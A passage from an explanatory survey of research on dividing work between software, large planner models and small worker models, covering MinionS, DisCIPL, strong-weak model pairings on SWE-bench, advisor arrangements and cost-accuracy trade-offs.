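| Choosing the operation | 22 | 9% → 86% | 95% → 86% | 100% → 86% |
| Finding the target | 22 | 5% → 91% | 45% → 91% | 68% → 91% |
| Filling in the arguments | 22 | 68% → 86% | 95% → 91% | 95% → 91% |
| Handling several edits at once | 13 | 0% → 85% | 62% → 85% | 85% → 85% |
| Naming an unlabeled part | 9 | 67% → 67% | 89% → 89% | 100% → 100% |
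| Overall | 88 | 27% → 85% | 77% → 89% | 89% → 90% |

With the software's help, the 0.5B model came within four points of Fable's score without it. The small model's average answer fell from 1,385 tokens to 26, and a full test run took 11 seconds instead of 92.

Much of the small model's improvement may come from no longer having to write a complete call. Before the split, 51 of its 88 results failed because the answer contained no readable operation. After the split, none failed for that reason, and the number of correct results also rose by 51, from 24 to 75.

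Forcing the model's answer into a valid format, while leaving all the choices to the model, is simpler than splitting the task but didn't help the 1.5B model. That model scored 70% with a forced format, 71% without one and 88% with the split. The forced format lowered Fable's score from 89% to 83%. Gowda doesn't report the same test for the 0.5B model, the model it could help most.

Naming unlabeled parts still depends on the model. The 0.5B model named six of the nine correctly, the 14B model eight, and Opus and Fable all nine. With so few items, the exact scores mean little. But naming matters more than its share of the test suggests, because the software can find a target only if someone has already labeled it. In a scene without labels, the model would again have to do the hard work of identifying the target.

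### What equal scores mean

After the split, all nine models scored 86% on choosing the operation, and eight of them scored 91% on finding the target. (Haiku scored 86% on targets, which Gowda can't explain.) Gowda calls this "parity by construction." If x is the request, H(x) is what the software works out from it, R is the question that remains, M is the model, and E checks and runs the call, then the result is

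E(H(x), M(R(x, H(x)))).

H(x) doesn't depend on the model, so replacing the model can't change a target or an operation that the software has supplied. The equal scores therefore follow from the design. Software that chose "delete" for every request would also give every model the same score. The experiment measures how good the software's choices are, and its choices of operation were worse than a good model's.

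Six of the nine models had chosen the correct operation at least 95% of the time on their own, and all six fell to 86%. Only the three smallest models improved at choosing the operation. Fable gained just one point overall because it got five more targets right but three fewer operations and one fewer set of arguments.

Giving a step to software raises the score on that step only if the software is right more often than the model it replaces. The software was more accurate than every model at finding targets, since even Fable had found only 68% by itself. At choosing operations, it was more accurate only than models with up to three billion parameters. Fable would therefore do better if the software found the target and Fable chose the operation. If its other scores stayed the same, it would get 82 of the 88 items right, or 93%.

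The right division of work therefore depends on the model, as it did when Zenkner and colleagues trained a decomposer for one particular solver, and it changes as models improve. A new model may choose operations better than the last one, but the system will stay at 86% until a programmer improves the rules or lets the model make more of the choices.

Software can help a very small model a great deal without making such choices. In *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*, Wang and Huang (2026) studied harnesses, the software that gives a model its tools, runs its calls and decides when the work is over. They gave 18 tasks to models with 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. Their own harness includes a rule that blocks repeated actions. Removing that one rule lowered the smallest model's average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and on eight tasks the model left no finished file. Switching off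 the harness's six checks on whether the work was complete made no clear difference to the scores.

But more software doesn't always help weak models most. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran ten Qwen and DeepSeek models with a minimal harness and with OpenCode, a much fuller one. On repairs to existing software, OpenCode's advantage shrank from 6.0 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. DeepSeek's weakest model gained little, its middle ones gained more, and its strongest gained almost nothing. On writing whole programs from scratch, only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. One likely reason is that OpenCode gives the model more tools to choose from, whereas Gowda's software reduces its choices.

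### How far the result reaches

The experiment covers one editor, and the person who built it also ran the tests. Gowda describes similar designs for physics set-up and for transferring recorded movements to new characters, but didn't measure them in the same way. Gowda also doesn't report whether the rules were finished before the test requests were written, which matters because it is easy to write rules that fit known examples.

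The test is also smaller than its 88 items suggest. Before the split, a full run took only 31 model calls, so many of the items probably score different parts of the same answer. The software chose the right operation for 19 of 22 items. Even if those items were a random sample of user requests, its true success rate could plausibly be from 65% to 97%. Most of the Claude results come from single runs.

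The method needs objects with fixed names, a complete list of them, and operations that either succeed fully or fail without leaving partial changes. Files, databases and web pages meet these conditions, but a photograph doesn't. Even in a suitable domain, somebody has to write and maintain the labels and rules, and Gowda gives no figure for that work. The expense may be minor for an application with thousands of users, but for a one-off task, calling a stronger model is probably cheaper. A large model can also write the program that directs small ones, as in MinionS and DisCIPL.

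### Rerunning only the step that failed

Software can also control the order of the steps while a model does all of them. Asthana, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime-Structured Task Decomposition for Agentic Coding Systems*, tested this with OpenAI's GPT-4 on two tasks: fixing three bugs in a small Python program, and finding out why a payment service had crashed. They compared three arrangements:

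- One prompt asks for everything.
- The model works through four or five steps in a fixed order. If a step fails, the system reruns it along with the steps that follow.
- The model does the same steps, but ordinary code checks the format of each answer before passing it on. If a step fails, the code reruns only that step.

The table gives the average number of tokens for a run without failures, and the additional tokens needed to recover from one failure.

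| Arrangement | Bug fixing, normal run | Bug fixing, one failure | Crash, normal run | Crash, one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 703 | 703 | 904 | 904 |
| Fixed order | 2,181 | 933 | 2,553 | 1,632 |
| Rerun only the failed step | 2,225 | 460 | 2,716 | 436 |

Asthana and colleagues emphasize that splitting a task doesn't by itself reduce the tokens needed to recover from a failure, since the fixed order needed more than the single prompt did. In the crash task, rerunning only the failed step took about half as many tokens as recovering with the single prompt. In the bug-fixing task, the comparison slightly favors rerunning only the failed step, because its 460 tokens cover a new fix but not its validation, while the fixed order's 933 tokens cover both.

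All three arrangements solved both tasks in all ten runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether splitting would let a weaker model do the work. Only two of 140 steps really failed, so the researchers had to simulate the failures they measured. A format check wouldn't catch a diagnosis that was well-formed but wrong. In Gowda's editor, all 13 of the 0.5B model's remaining errors were in readable answers.

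In these tests, the additional steps use more tokens than splitting saves on failures. Splitting the crash task adds 1,812 tokens to a normal run and saves 468 per failure, so it reduces total token use only if a run fails about four times on average. For bug fixing, the figure is about six.

Long inputs would change this. Suppose the crash report came with a 20,000-token log that only the first step needed. With a single prompt, the model would have to reread the log after every failure, while rerunning a later step would still take about 436 tokens. Splitting would then save tokens if as few as one run in eleven failed.

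## MinionS and DisCIPL: a large model writes a program that directs small ones

In Gowda's editor, a programmer wrote the rules that decide what is left for the model to do. A large model can also write such rules, as a new program for each task. MinionS does this for questions about long documents, and DisCIPL does it for short texts that must follow strict rules. In both systems, the generated code only organizes the work, and the final output is an answer or a piece of text. The small models never write code, so the results don't show how well they program.

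### How MinionS divides a document

*Minions* (Narayan, Biderman and colleagues, February 2025) studies the case where a user has a question about a long document on their laptop. A small model on the laptop can read the document for free but often gets the answer wrong. With GPT-4o, a large model in the cloud, the user pays for every token it reads. The paper's MinionS method therefore has GPT-4o plan the work without seeing the document.

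Suppose the document is AMD's annual report for 2015, and the user wants depreciation and amortization as a percentage of revenue.

1. GPT-4o receives the question and writes a Python function that creates a list of jobs. Each job pairs one instruction with one piece of the text.
2. Software on the laptop runs the function on the report, and the small model does the jobs in parallel. For each job it returns an answer with a short explanation and a quotation, or reports that the piece doesn't contain the information. The software discards the empty replies.
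3. GPT-4o reads the remaining replies. It either answers the question, here by dividing one figure by the other, or writes a new function for another round.

A simplified function for this question could look like this:

```
def prepare_jobs(report, last_jobs):
    jobs = []
    for piece in split_by_pages(report, pages=5):
        for task in ["Extract total revenue for 2015.",
                     "Extract depreciation and amortization for 2015."]:
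            jobs.append(Job(piece, task))
    return jobs
```

A 200-page report gives 40 pieces and 80 jobs. GPT-4o writes the same few lines however long the report is.

### MinionS compared with a chat and with GPT-4o alone

Narayan and colleagues first tried a simpler setup called Minion, in which the two models exchange messages and only the small one receives the document. GPT-4o tended to send complicated instructions about the whole text, so the researchers tested how text length and multi-part instructions affected Llama 3.2 3B's performance.

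Longer passages moderately reduced the model's accuracy at extracting the right fact, from 59% at 512 tokens to 46% at 65,500 tokens. Adding parts to the instruction reduced accuracy more, from 70% for one part to 40% for two, 20% for three and 15% for four. If an answer counts only when every part is right, four independent parts at 70% each would give 24% accuracy, so most of this drop may not come from the model being confused by the extra parts. Separate jobs still help, because GPT-4o can use the parts that succeeded and ask again for the rest.

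The main comparison covers financial reports, medical records and scientific papers, with average lengths of 54,000 to 143,000 tokens. The costs include only GPT-4o's tokens, not the laptop's work.

| Arrangement | Local model | Average accuracy | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o reads everything | none | 72.4% | $0.233 |
| Local model alone | Llama 8B | 44.4% | – |
| Chat | Llama 8B | 63.0% | $0.008 |
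| MinionS | Llama 8B | 70.9% | $0.042 |
| Local model alone | Llama 3B | 21.3% | – |
| Chat | Llama 3B | 51.8% | $0.010 |
| MinionS | Llama 3B | 66.2% | $0.052 |

With the 8B model, MinionS comes within two points of GPT-4o's accuracy at less than a fifth of the cost, but with a 1B model it reaches only about half of GPT-4o's accuracy. MinionS was more accurate than the chat on the medical records and scientific papers. On the financial reports, the two were equally accurate with the 8B model (80.4%), and the chat cost less than a seventh as much.

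The 3B model is less accurate than the 8B model and makes MinionS more expensive, because it sends GPT-4o more text. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) reports a similar pattern. When local models condensed a text for a cloud model, those with 7 to 12 billion parameters were up to 4.6 times as token-efficient as those with 1 to 1.5 billion.

Ordinary search software works well on some of these tasks. On the financial reports, GPT-4o did better with 50 or more passages chosen by keyword search than with the whole document. But search works badly when the relevant information is spread throughout the text. For summaries of whole novels, a judge model gave MinionS 3.0 out of 5 and GPT-4o 3.1, while two search-based systems got 2.4 and 2.5.

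### Smaller pieces, more rounds and weaker planners

Cutting documents into pieces of 5 pages instead of 100 raised accuracy by 11.7 points, but GPT-4o had to process 2.4 times as many tokens. Increasing the number of instructions per round from one to 16 raised accuracy by as much as 14 points and doubled the tokens GPT-4o processed. Using more than 16 instructions lowered accuracy.

Additional rounds also improve accuracy but cost more. In the chat, raising the limit from one round to five added 8.5 points. In MinionS, each extra round added about 6 points when GPT-4o kept notes on what it had learned.

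The planner matters at least as much as these settings. With Llama 3B as the worker, MinionS correctly answered 70% of the questions about medical records when GPT-4o was the planner, 62% with GPT-4 Turbo and 22% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Llama 3B alone answered 35% correctly, so adding GPT-3.5 Turbo made the results worse. The planner also combines the worker's answers, and these figures don't show whether GPT-3.5 Turbo did badly at planning, combining or both.

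### When a long text can be divided

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, separate three ways in which dividing a text can lose accuracy:

- **Dependence between pieces.** The answer may rest on facts in different pieces that mean little on their own. Even perfect work on every piece then isn't enough.
- **Combining.** The model that merges the partial answers may do it badly, even if all of them are right.
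- **Worker errors.** The models that read the pieces make mistakes, and they make more of them as the pieces get longer.

Each loss reduces the score to a fraction of its value, and the three fractions multiply, as do the chances of splitting, solving and merging a task correctly. A single model that reads everything avoids the first two losses but makes more mistakes as the text grows.

Workers can split the task of finding the second-smallest number in a long list if they get the right instruction. Suppose the pieces are [3, 8, 5] and [4, 9, 7], so the answer is 4. If each worker returns the second-smallest number in its own piece, the results are 5 and 7, which don't include the answer. Together AI's *Plan, divide, and conquer* (2026), a summary of the research, uses this task to show what a planner contributes. The planner has each worker return its two smallest numbers, which gives 3,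 5, 4 and 7, and the combining model can pick out the 4.

The task of working out a masked character's name from a long script is hard to split into separate parts. One scene may show that the character is somebody's sister, and another may give the name of that person's sister. A worker that sees only one of these scenes has no reason to report the clue.

The table shows how Llama 3.1 70B did on texts of 128,000 tokens. In the number task, the model had to find numbers of various ranks, such as the second smallest. The scores for open questions measure overlap with the correct answer.

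| Size of each piece, in tokens | Finding a number | Open questions | Naming the character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 44% | 4% |
| 4,000 | 50% | 55% | 5% |
| 16,000 | 57% | 63% | 7% |
| 64,000 | 39% | 41% | 17% |
| Not divided | 9% | 56% | 18% |

GPT-4o found the right number 33% of the time when it read the whole list at once, so the weaker model did better than GPT-4o when the list was divided. One line of Python would find the number every time. Dividing the list can't make up for a worker that also fails on short pieces, such as Llama 3.2 3B, which found the number only 23% of the time in a list of 1,000 tokens.

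For open questions, pieces of 16,000 tokens worked best. Smaller ones separated facts that belonged together, and the model had trouble with larger ones. Trying each size on five documents was usually enough to find one that worked about as well as the best.

Xu and colleagues also prove that dividing the text must work better beyond some length, but this follows largely from their assumptions that a single model's loss, measured as a logarithm, grows faster than the length of the text and that each piece adds only a limited loss. At that length, both methods could be nearly useless, because the divided system's score may still shrink exponentially with the number of pieces. The experiments are better evidence, though the main ones used models from 2024, and newer models may handle longer texts before dividing helps.

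### DisCIPL: a program that controls each word

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, April 2025) uses generated code to control a small model while it writes. In its system, DisCIPL, GPT-4o is the planner, and copies of Llama 3.2 1B, called followers, write the text.

One task asks for a sentence of exactly 18 words in which the fourth is "Glasgow", the eighth "in" and the eleventh "and". GPT-4o writes a program that works roughly as follows:

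1. Llama starts many drafts of the sentence at once and writes three words of each.
2. The program adds "Glasgow" to every draft and multiplies the draft's score by the probability that Llama gave the word at that point.
3. The software drops drafts with low scores and replaces them with copies of those with high scores. "The students at Glasgow" survives, while "The big brown Glasgow" probably doesn't.
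4. The drafts continue to the next required word in the same way, and finally to the eighteenth word.

If the program is correct, every finished draft obeys the rules, and the scores serve only to select drafts that sound natural. This selection method is called sequential Monte Carlo.

Grand and colleagues tested DisCIPL on writing sentences and paragraphs under such rules, and on four longer puzzles, including a poem with eight lines of eight words each and a shopping list within a budget. The table shows how often the result followed all the rules.

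| Method | Sentences | Paragraphs | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B alone | 4% | 60% | 8% |
| Llama 1B, program only checks finished texts | 11% | 79% | 25% |
| Llama 1B, program controls the writing | 81% | 88% | 42% |
| The same, with an expert's program as a model | 94% | 89% | 70% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 87% | 25% |
| o1 alone | 95% | 99% | 82% |

Checking finished sentences helped little because Llama almost never wrote a valid one. On three of the four kinds of sentence task, it never succeeded without the program, so more attempts would not have helped. The program succeeds by counting and placing the words itself, so Llama only has to make the rest of the sentence fit.

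The comparison with GPT-4o favors DisCIPL, which chose from 32 drafts per sentence, while GPT-4o's score is its average for a single attempt. GPT-4o wrote a sentence with the required number of characters only 7% of the time, but if every attempt had that chance, 32 attempts would include at least one correct sentence 90% of the time. The generated checks were accurate enough to find it. Grand and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o with 32 attempts and these checks.

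Obeying the rules also made the sentences less natural. GPT-4o-mini rated their coherence at 5.7 out of 10 for DisCIPL, 9.1 for GPT-4o, and 7.7 for o1, the leading reasoning model at the time. MIT CSAIL's *New method enables small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks* describes DisCIPL's coherence as similar to o1's, but these ratings don't support that. It also reports that DisCIPL cost 80.2% less than o1, with 40.1% shorter reasoning. Part of the saving comes from the followers, which cost 1,000 to 10,000 times less per token than comparable reasoning models.

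On some tasks GPT-4o alone did better than DisCIPL. It wrote a sentence containing three given words 96% of the time, compared with 53% for DisCIPL. The generated programs tended to compare drafts after every word, using a scoring prompt that specified only a sensible sentence. A draft that had just used one of the required words often scored lower than the others, so the software dropped it.

Other failures were ordinary bugs in the programs. One program produced exactly 102 characters, as required, and then added a punctuation mark. Another converted each word to lower case before comparing it with "Oxford", so it never found a match. A better follower wouldn't have fixed either mistake. To write the programs, GPT-4o also relied on examples in its prompt that the researchers had written for similar tasks. Adding an example for the task itself raised the puzzle score from 42% to 70%, so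 much of the remaining difficulty lay in the planning.

### A program with one question for the small model

Sometimes a generated program can do nearly everything itself. Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), in *Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, tested this on AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated apps for messages, payments and files. In one task, the user wants to repay Kristin for groceries, and the amount is somewhere in their text messages. The cloud model's program takes 17 steps, and 16 of them are ordinary code. The other one asks a small model on the user's device, with a call such as

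```
amount = slm("How much do I owe Kristin for groceries?",
             context=messages, output_type="float")
```

The messages normally stay on the device. If the program crashes, the cloud model gets the error message and writes a new version, up to five in total. An error message can include some of the user's data, but Radovič and colleagues found messages, notes or file contents in only 12 of the 2,917 errors they examined.

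| Who reads the user's data | Tasks solved, Qwen3.5 122B as planner | Tasks solved, Qwen3.6 27B as planner |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (code only) | 42% | 46% |
| Local 0.8B model | 49% | 52% |
| Local 2B model | 51% | 61% |
| Local 9B model | 52% | 61% |
| The planner itself, step by step | 57% | 81% |

A 2B model was as useful as a 9B one, within the margin of error of about four points. Models this small solved no tasks when they had to choose every step themselves, so here the split clearly lowered the capability the local model needed. Part of the gain comes from longer instructions to the planner, which slightly improved results even on tasks where the program never called the small model.

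Planning without seeing the data reduces performance, by 20 percentage points for the 27B planner. It also makes mistakes harder to correct. When the small model couldn't find the requested information, the planner's next program failed with the same type of error 56% of the time.

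## Fixing GitHub issues with a strong and a weak model

The small models in MinionS and DisCIPL read documents and wrote sentences. Other researchers have paired a strong and a weak model to repair real software, which requires writing code.

The usual test is SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests ("issues") from Python projects on GitHub. Suppose the KWIC program has grown into a library of several hundred files, and a user reports that it crashes on an empty line. The model receives this report and a copy of the library from before the developers fixed the problem. It has to write a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. The patch must then pass hidden tests. Some of these failed before the developers' fix, and others check that the patch hasn't broken anything that already worked. SWE-bench Lite is a subset of 300 issues.

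Agentless, a system from 2024, split the work of fixing an issue into three fixed stages: locating the fault, writing the repair and checking it. Its designers chose the stages, so the model didn't have to plan. An Agentless run cost about $0.25, according to *An Empirical Study on Strong-Weak Model Collaboration for Repo-level Code Generation* (Gandhi, Naik and colleagues, 2025), while SWE-agent, which lets the model choose its own steps, had a spending limit of $4 per run.

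### Twelve ways to pair two models

Gandhi and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, used a simpler version called Agentless Lite. Search software picks five files that seem relevant to the issue, and the model finds the bug and writes the patch in one answer. If the answer isn't in the right format, the model tries again, up to ten times, but no step checks whether the patch fixes the bug.

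They compared twelve ways of combining a strong and a weak model on SWE-bench Lite, using six pairs of models. In some of these methods, the strong model writes background information for the weak one. In others, the two models work in a fixed order, or one of them decides which should handle the issue. The table shows the main results for two of the pairs, with the total cost for all 300 issues.

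| Arrangement | o4-mini with GPT-4o-mini | Cost | o3-mini with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model alone | 45.3% | $33 | 33.7% | $46 |
| Weak model alone | 15.3% | $5 | 20.3% | $7 |
| Strong model first, weak model corrects the format | 41.7% | $25 | 33.0% | $28 |
| Weak model first, strong model if there is no valid patch | 15.3% | $6 | 20.7% | $9 |
| Weak model decides who takes the issue | 24.0% | $18 | 29.0% | $33 |
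| Weak model cuts the code down, strong model writes the patch | 27.3% | $56 | 16.0% | $55 |
| Strong model plans, weak model writes the patch | 29.3% | $30 | 25.3% | $29 |
| Strong model summarizes the repository, weak model writes the patch | 14.3% | $5 | 18.3% | $13 |
| Weak model, 13 to 16 attempts, counted if any is correct | 21.7% | $35 | 25.7% | $43 |

Gandhi and colleagues emphasize the third row, where o3-mini and Qwen together nearly match o3-mini alone at 60% of the cost. But o3-mini still did the hard step of finding the bug and writing the first patch for every issue, and that step was no easier than before. Qwen took over only when o3-mini's answer was in the wrong format, which happened on about 31% of the issues.

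The saving comes from the retries. The first attempts by o3-mini cost $21 and solved 79 issues. Having o3-mini make the retries too cost another $25 and solved 22 more issues. Having Qwen make them instead cost about $6 and solved 20 more. The retries still require some ability. When the 7B version of Qwen made them, it fixed the format of some of o3-mini's answers, but the total stayed at 79.

Choosing a better strong model made more difference than any arrangement of the strong and weak models. OpenAI's o4-mini, released a few months after o3-mini, had a solve rate 12 points higher on its own than o3-mini paired with a weak model, and cost $6 more.

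Starting with the weak model saved a lot of money but solved hardly any additional issues. GPT-4o-mini usually produced a patch in the right format, so the system called o4-mini for only 8% of the issues, even though most of GPT-4o-mini's patches were wrong. Starting with a less capable model could even lead to more solved issues. Qwen 7B failed the format check so often that o3-mini took over 62% of the issues, and the pair solved 19.3%, compared with 16.7% when the more capable Qwen 14B went first. PaT and COPE avoid much of this problem because they test the first attempt instead of checking only its format.

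When the strong model, o4-mini, sorted the issues into simple and complex, the system cost $36 and solved 21.3% of them. This was more expensive than using o4-mini alone and less than half as successful.

Having the weak model cut down the code was also a poor choice in these tests, solving fewer issues than a single attempt by the strong model in all six pairs. *An Empirical Study* nevertheless describes it as a high-risk method that often solves more issues.

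### Plans for one issue and facts about the whole repository

Giving GPT-4o-mini a plan for the specific issue nearly doubled its success rate, from 15.3% to 29.3%. The plan named the faulty files, explained the cause and described a fix without code. A list of questions and answers about the issue also raised the rate, to 25.7%.

General information about the repository didn't help. With a summary of the repository, the six pairs solved between six fewer and three more issues. Examples of earlier fixes from the same project often lowered the score as well. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that such information is too coarse and distracts the weak model from the issue.

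However, having o4-mini write the plans cost roughly as much as having it attempt every issue once, which cost $24 and solved 38.0% of them. A plan saves money only if it takes much less work than the code, and a bug fix may be just a few lines long once somebody understands the bug. The planner also has to be good. Qwen 7B scored 4.7% both with and without plans from GPT-4o-mini.

The plans mostly helped the weak model find the code to change. GPT-4o-mini's patches covered 28% of the lines that needed changing when it worked alone and 44% with o4-mini's plans, close to the 47% o4-mini covered alone. Yet o4-mini solved 16 percentage points more of the issues. Finding the right lines was therefore only part of the difficulty, and GPT-4o-mini still had trouble writing the repair.

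*ORACLE-SWE* (2026) compares how much different kinds of information help a weaker model fix an issue. A strong model first worked out one kind of information about each issue and gave it to the weaker model, which then attempted the fix. On Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied the information and GPT-5 wrote the fix. Knowing the location of the fault raised GPT-5's success by 6%, while knowing how to reproduce the bug raised it by 28%. When GPT-5 supplied the information to the older GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, the gains were 12% and 26%. A way to reproduce the bug probably helps so much because the weaker model can use it to check its own patch, which it can't do with the hidden tests.

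### A manager that never sees the code

In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, the strong model wrote its plan after reading the retrieved code. Liu (2026), in *Can AI Models Direct Each Other?*, gave the strong model no access to the repository. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the manager and GPT-5-mini the worker, on 200 issues from SWE-bench Lite:

1. The manager reads the issue and writes two or three questions, such as how a certain function handles missing values.
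2. The worker searches the repository and reports its findings in ordinary language. The manager can ask further questions, for up to three rounds in all.
3. The manager writes a plan with the cause of the bug, the places to change and, ideally, the exact text to replace.
4. The worker writes the patch. The manager reviews it and can ask for changes, again for up to three rounds.

The table gives the results with Liu's estimates of the tokens used per issue.

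| Arrangement | Issues solved | Sonnet tokens | GPT-5-mini tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet manages GPT-5-mini | 62% | 6,600 | 60,000 |
| Sonnet alone | 60% | 30,000 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini works freely, Sonnet only reviews | 53% | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| GPT-5-mini alone | 51% | 0 | 15,000 |
| GPT-5-mini manages GPT-5-mini (50 issues) | 42% | 0 | 75,000 |

With a strong manager, the weak worker did about as well as the strong model working alone. The review loop accounts for only 2 of the 11 points the worker gained, and the rest came with the questions and the plan. Since the plan was supposed to include the exact changes, Sonnet often did much of the programming too. GPT-5-mini mainly read files, applied the changes and dealt with anything the plan missed. In one case, it added a parameter that the fix needed and that Sonnet couldn't have known about from the reports.

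With the weak manager, 42% of the 50 issues were fixed, compared with 44% for GPT-5-mini alone. The difference is one issue, which is too small to show that a weak manager does harm, as Liu claims it does. But adding the weak manager used five times as many tokens for no visible gain. Liu reports that the weak manager's plans sounded plausible but often named files that didn't exist or missed the cause of the bug, and that the worker followed them anyway.

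The two-point lead over Sonnet alone is also small. Liu compared three styles of instruction on 50 issues and kept the best, which solved 32. Sonnet alone solved 29 of what appear to be the same 50. On the other 150 issues, the chosen style solved 92 and Sonnet alone solved 91.

Whether the arrangement saves money depends on the two models' prices. It uses more than twice as many tokens as Sonnet alone, but most of them are GPT-5-mini's. If every token of a given model costs the same, the pair is cheaper when a GPT-5-mini token costs less than 39% of a Sonnet token. This threshold is rough because Liu estimated the token counts from typical prompt and session lengths. Liu also didn't test GPT-5-mini alone with four attempts per issue, which would have used as many GPT-5-mini tokens as the pair does.

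The manager was deliberately denied access to the code. In early trials on five issues, a manager that could read files tended to conclude wrongly that the bug was already fixed, and the system solved at most one issue. Without file access, the system solved two issues, and three once follow-up questions were allowed. Five issues are too few to establish much, but the model may have made this mistake because it had memorized the repaired version of a well-known project during training.

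*SWE-Edit* (2026) divides the work differently. GPT-5 again handles the difficult part, which here is making the decisions, and GPT-5-mini reads and edits the files, which mainly uses up tokens. The paper reports better results and lower costs than with a single agent.

### A cheap model that asks for advice

A manager costs money on every issue, even an easy one. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) describes putting the cheaper model in charge instead. This model, the executor, works on the whole task and can call a stronger model, the advisor, as a tool. The advisor reads everything the executor has done so far and replies with a plan, a correction or a recommendation to stop. It can't use tools or edit files. Nobody splits the task in advance, so the executor has to notice when it needs help.

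The advice is only 400 to 700 tokens long, or 1,400 to 1,800 with the advisor's reasoning, according to Anthropic's *Advisor tool* documentation. The user also pays the advisor's higher price for the text it reads, and that text gets longer as the task goes on.

Anthropic reports that on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 problems in nine programming languages, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.7 points higher and cost 11.9% less with Opus 4.6 as its advisor than alone. According to a footnote, however, Sonnet reasoned before answering when it worked alone but not when it had the advisor, so some or all of the saving may come from switching off that reasoning. Sonnet also received a special prompt when it had the advisor, which may have contributed to the higher score.

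*Ask Your Advisor* (Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the same idea with Google's models. Gemini 3 Flash did the work, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave advice. The agent software allowed requests for advice before each new instruction, when progress stalled, and before the patch was delivered. The researchers used 50 issues from SWE-bench Verified to compare several ways of deciding when to ask. The limit was four requests per issue, except in the second-to-last row of the table.

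| Who decides when to ask | Issues solved | Cost | Requests per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (Flash alone) | 18% | $11 | 0 |
| The model that directs the agent | 29% | $16 | 0.4 |
| Chance | 28% | $17 | 2.5 |
| Fixed rules based on Anthropic's recommendations | 41% | $22 | 2.8 |
| A learned rule (ARIA) | 48% | $22 | 2.8 |
| Ask at every opportunity, up to ten times | 55% | $28 | about 5 |
| Pro alone | 62% | $46 | – |

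The directing model rarely requested advice, and about three-quarters of its requests came in the last third of the work. This is a weakness in any arrangement where the cheaper model has to detect its own difficulties. Similarly, FunCoder's model rarely split the functions it later got wrong. Anthropic's documentation describes a similar problem with Claude Haiku 4.5. A reminder to request advice raised Haiku's success rate by about 7 points in Anthropic's tests, but an early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points on tasks where a model normally made its first request much later.

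ARIA decides when to ask for advice instead of leaving that decision to the model. It sorts each moment into one of 24 situations based on the stage of the work, whether the last output contained an error, and whether the agent has already had advice. It learns from practice runs on 50 other issues in which situations asking is worthwhile. On SWE-bench, about half of its requests for advice came just before the agent submitted its patch.

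Sowietzki and colleagues conclude that the timing of advice matters more than the amount. This holds with a limit of four requests, where asking at every opportunity solved only 34% of issues, probably because the requests ran out before the end. But with a limit of ten, asking at every opportunity solved more issues than ARIA and cost only slightly more per solved issue ($1.02 compared with $0.92). Flash alone cost $1.28 per solved issue because it failed so often, and Pro alone cost $1.48.

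Good advice helps only if the executor can use it. In 58% of the issues that ARIA failed to solve, the main problem was that Flash received relevant advice but didn't act on it.

A system can also save money without plans or advice. In *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026) start every issue with GLM-4.7-Flash, a 30-billion-parameter model. If it fails or takes too long, the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.7 starts over. They calculated from logs of separate runs on 466 issues that this would solve as many issues as the large model alone with 16.4% fewer GPU-hours, and would save up to 33% on easy issues. Choosing a model for each issue based on human estimates of difficulty would save only slightly more, 17.9%.

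The small model did well on easy issues and badly on issues that would take an experienced engineer more than an hour. The cascade doesn't make the hard issues any easier for the small model, so the savings depend on how many issues are easy.

### Newer and harder benchmarks

SWE-bench Lite comes from the same collection of issues as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that some of Verified's tests require details the issues don't mention, and that models that had seen the problems in training were more likely to pass. Lite probably has similar weaknesses. Having seen the problems matters especially when a strong model plans for a weak one, because the strong model can put a fix it remembers into the plan. The weak model then solves the issue with help that wouldn't be available for a new bug.

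OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Anthropic has tested its advisor arrangement on that benchmark with newer models. Claude Sonnet 5, advised by Fable 5 about once per task, reached about 92% of Fable 5's score at 63% of the cost, according to Anthropic's figures in The Decoder's *Anthropic's fix for Fable 5's high cost*. The cost per solved task was therefore about a third lower. But the 92% includes every task that Sonnet 5 could have solved without advice. For example, if Fable 5 solved 80 tasks out of 100, the pair would solve about 74, and if Sonnet 5 alone solved 70, the advice would have added only four. According to Anthropic's documentation, the benefit also shrinks as the executor's ability approaches the advisor's.

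The gains also vary with the kind of task. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a varied set of command-line tasks, ARIA closed 44% of the gap between Flash and Pro, compared with 68% on SWE-bench. Sowietzki and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of tasks, since a rule learned on one kind may not suit another.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports that on a revised version with 642 tasks, the Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each solved between 95% and 98% of the tasks working alone, including at least 41 of the 51 classed as hard. When one model is this strong, adding a second can do little on such tasks except lower the cost. Larger jobs, such as building a whole program from scratch, leave more room for dividing the work between models.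 The software company Cursor tried building one with frontier models as planners and cheaper models as workers.

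## Cursor's SQLite project: frontier planners and cheaper workers

SQLite is a small database engine that runs on phones and inside web browsers and many other programs. In July 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI agents, had a large group of agents write a new version of it in the programming language Rust. Lin describes the experiment in *Agent swarms and the new model economics* and calls such a group a swarm.

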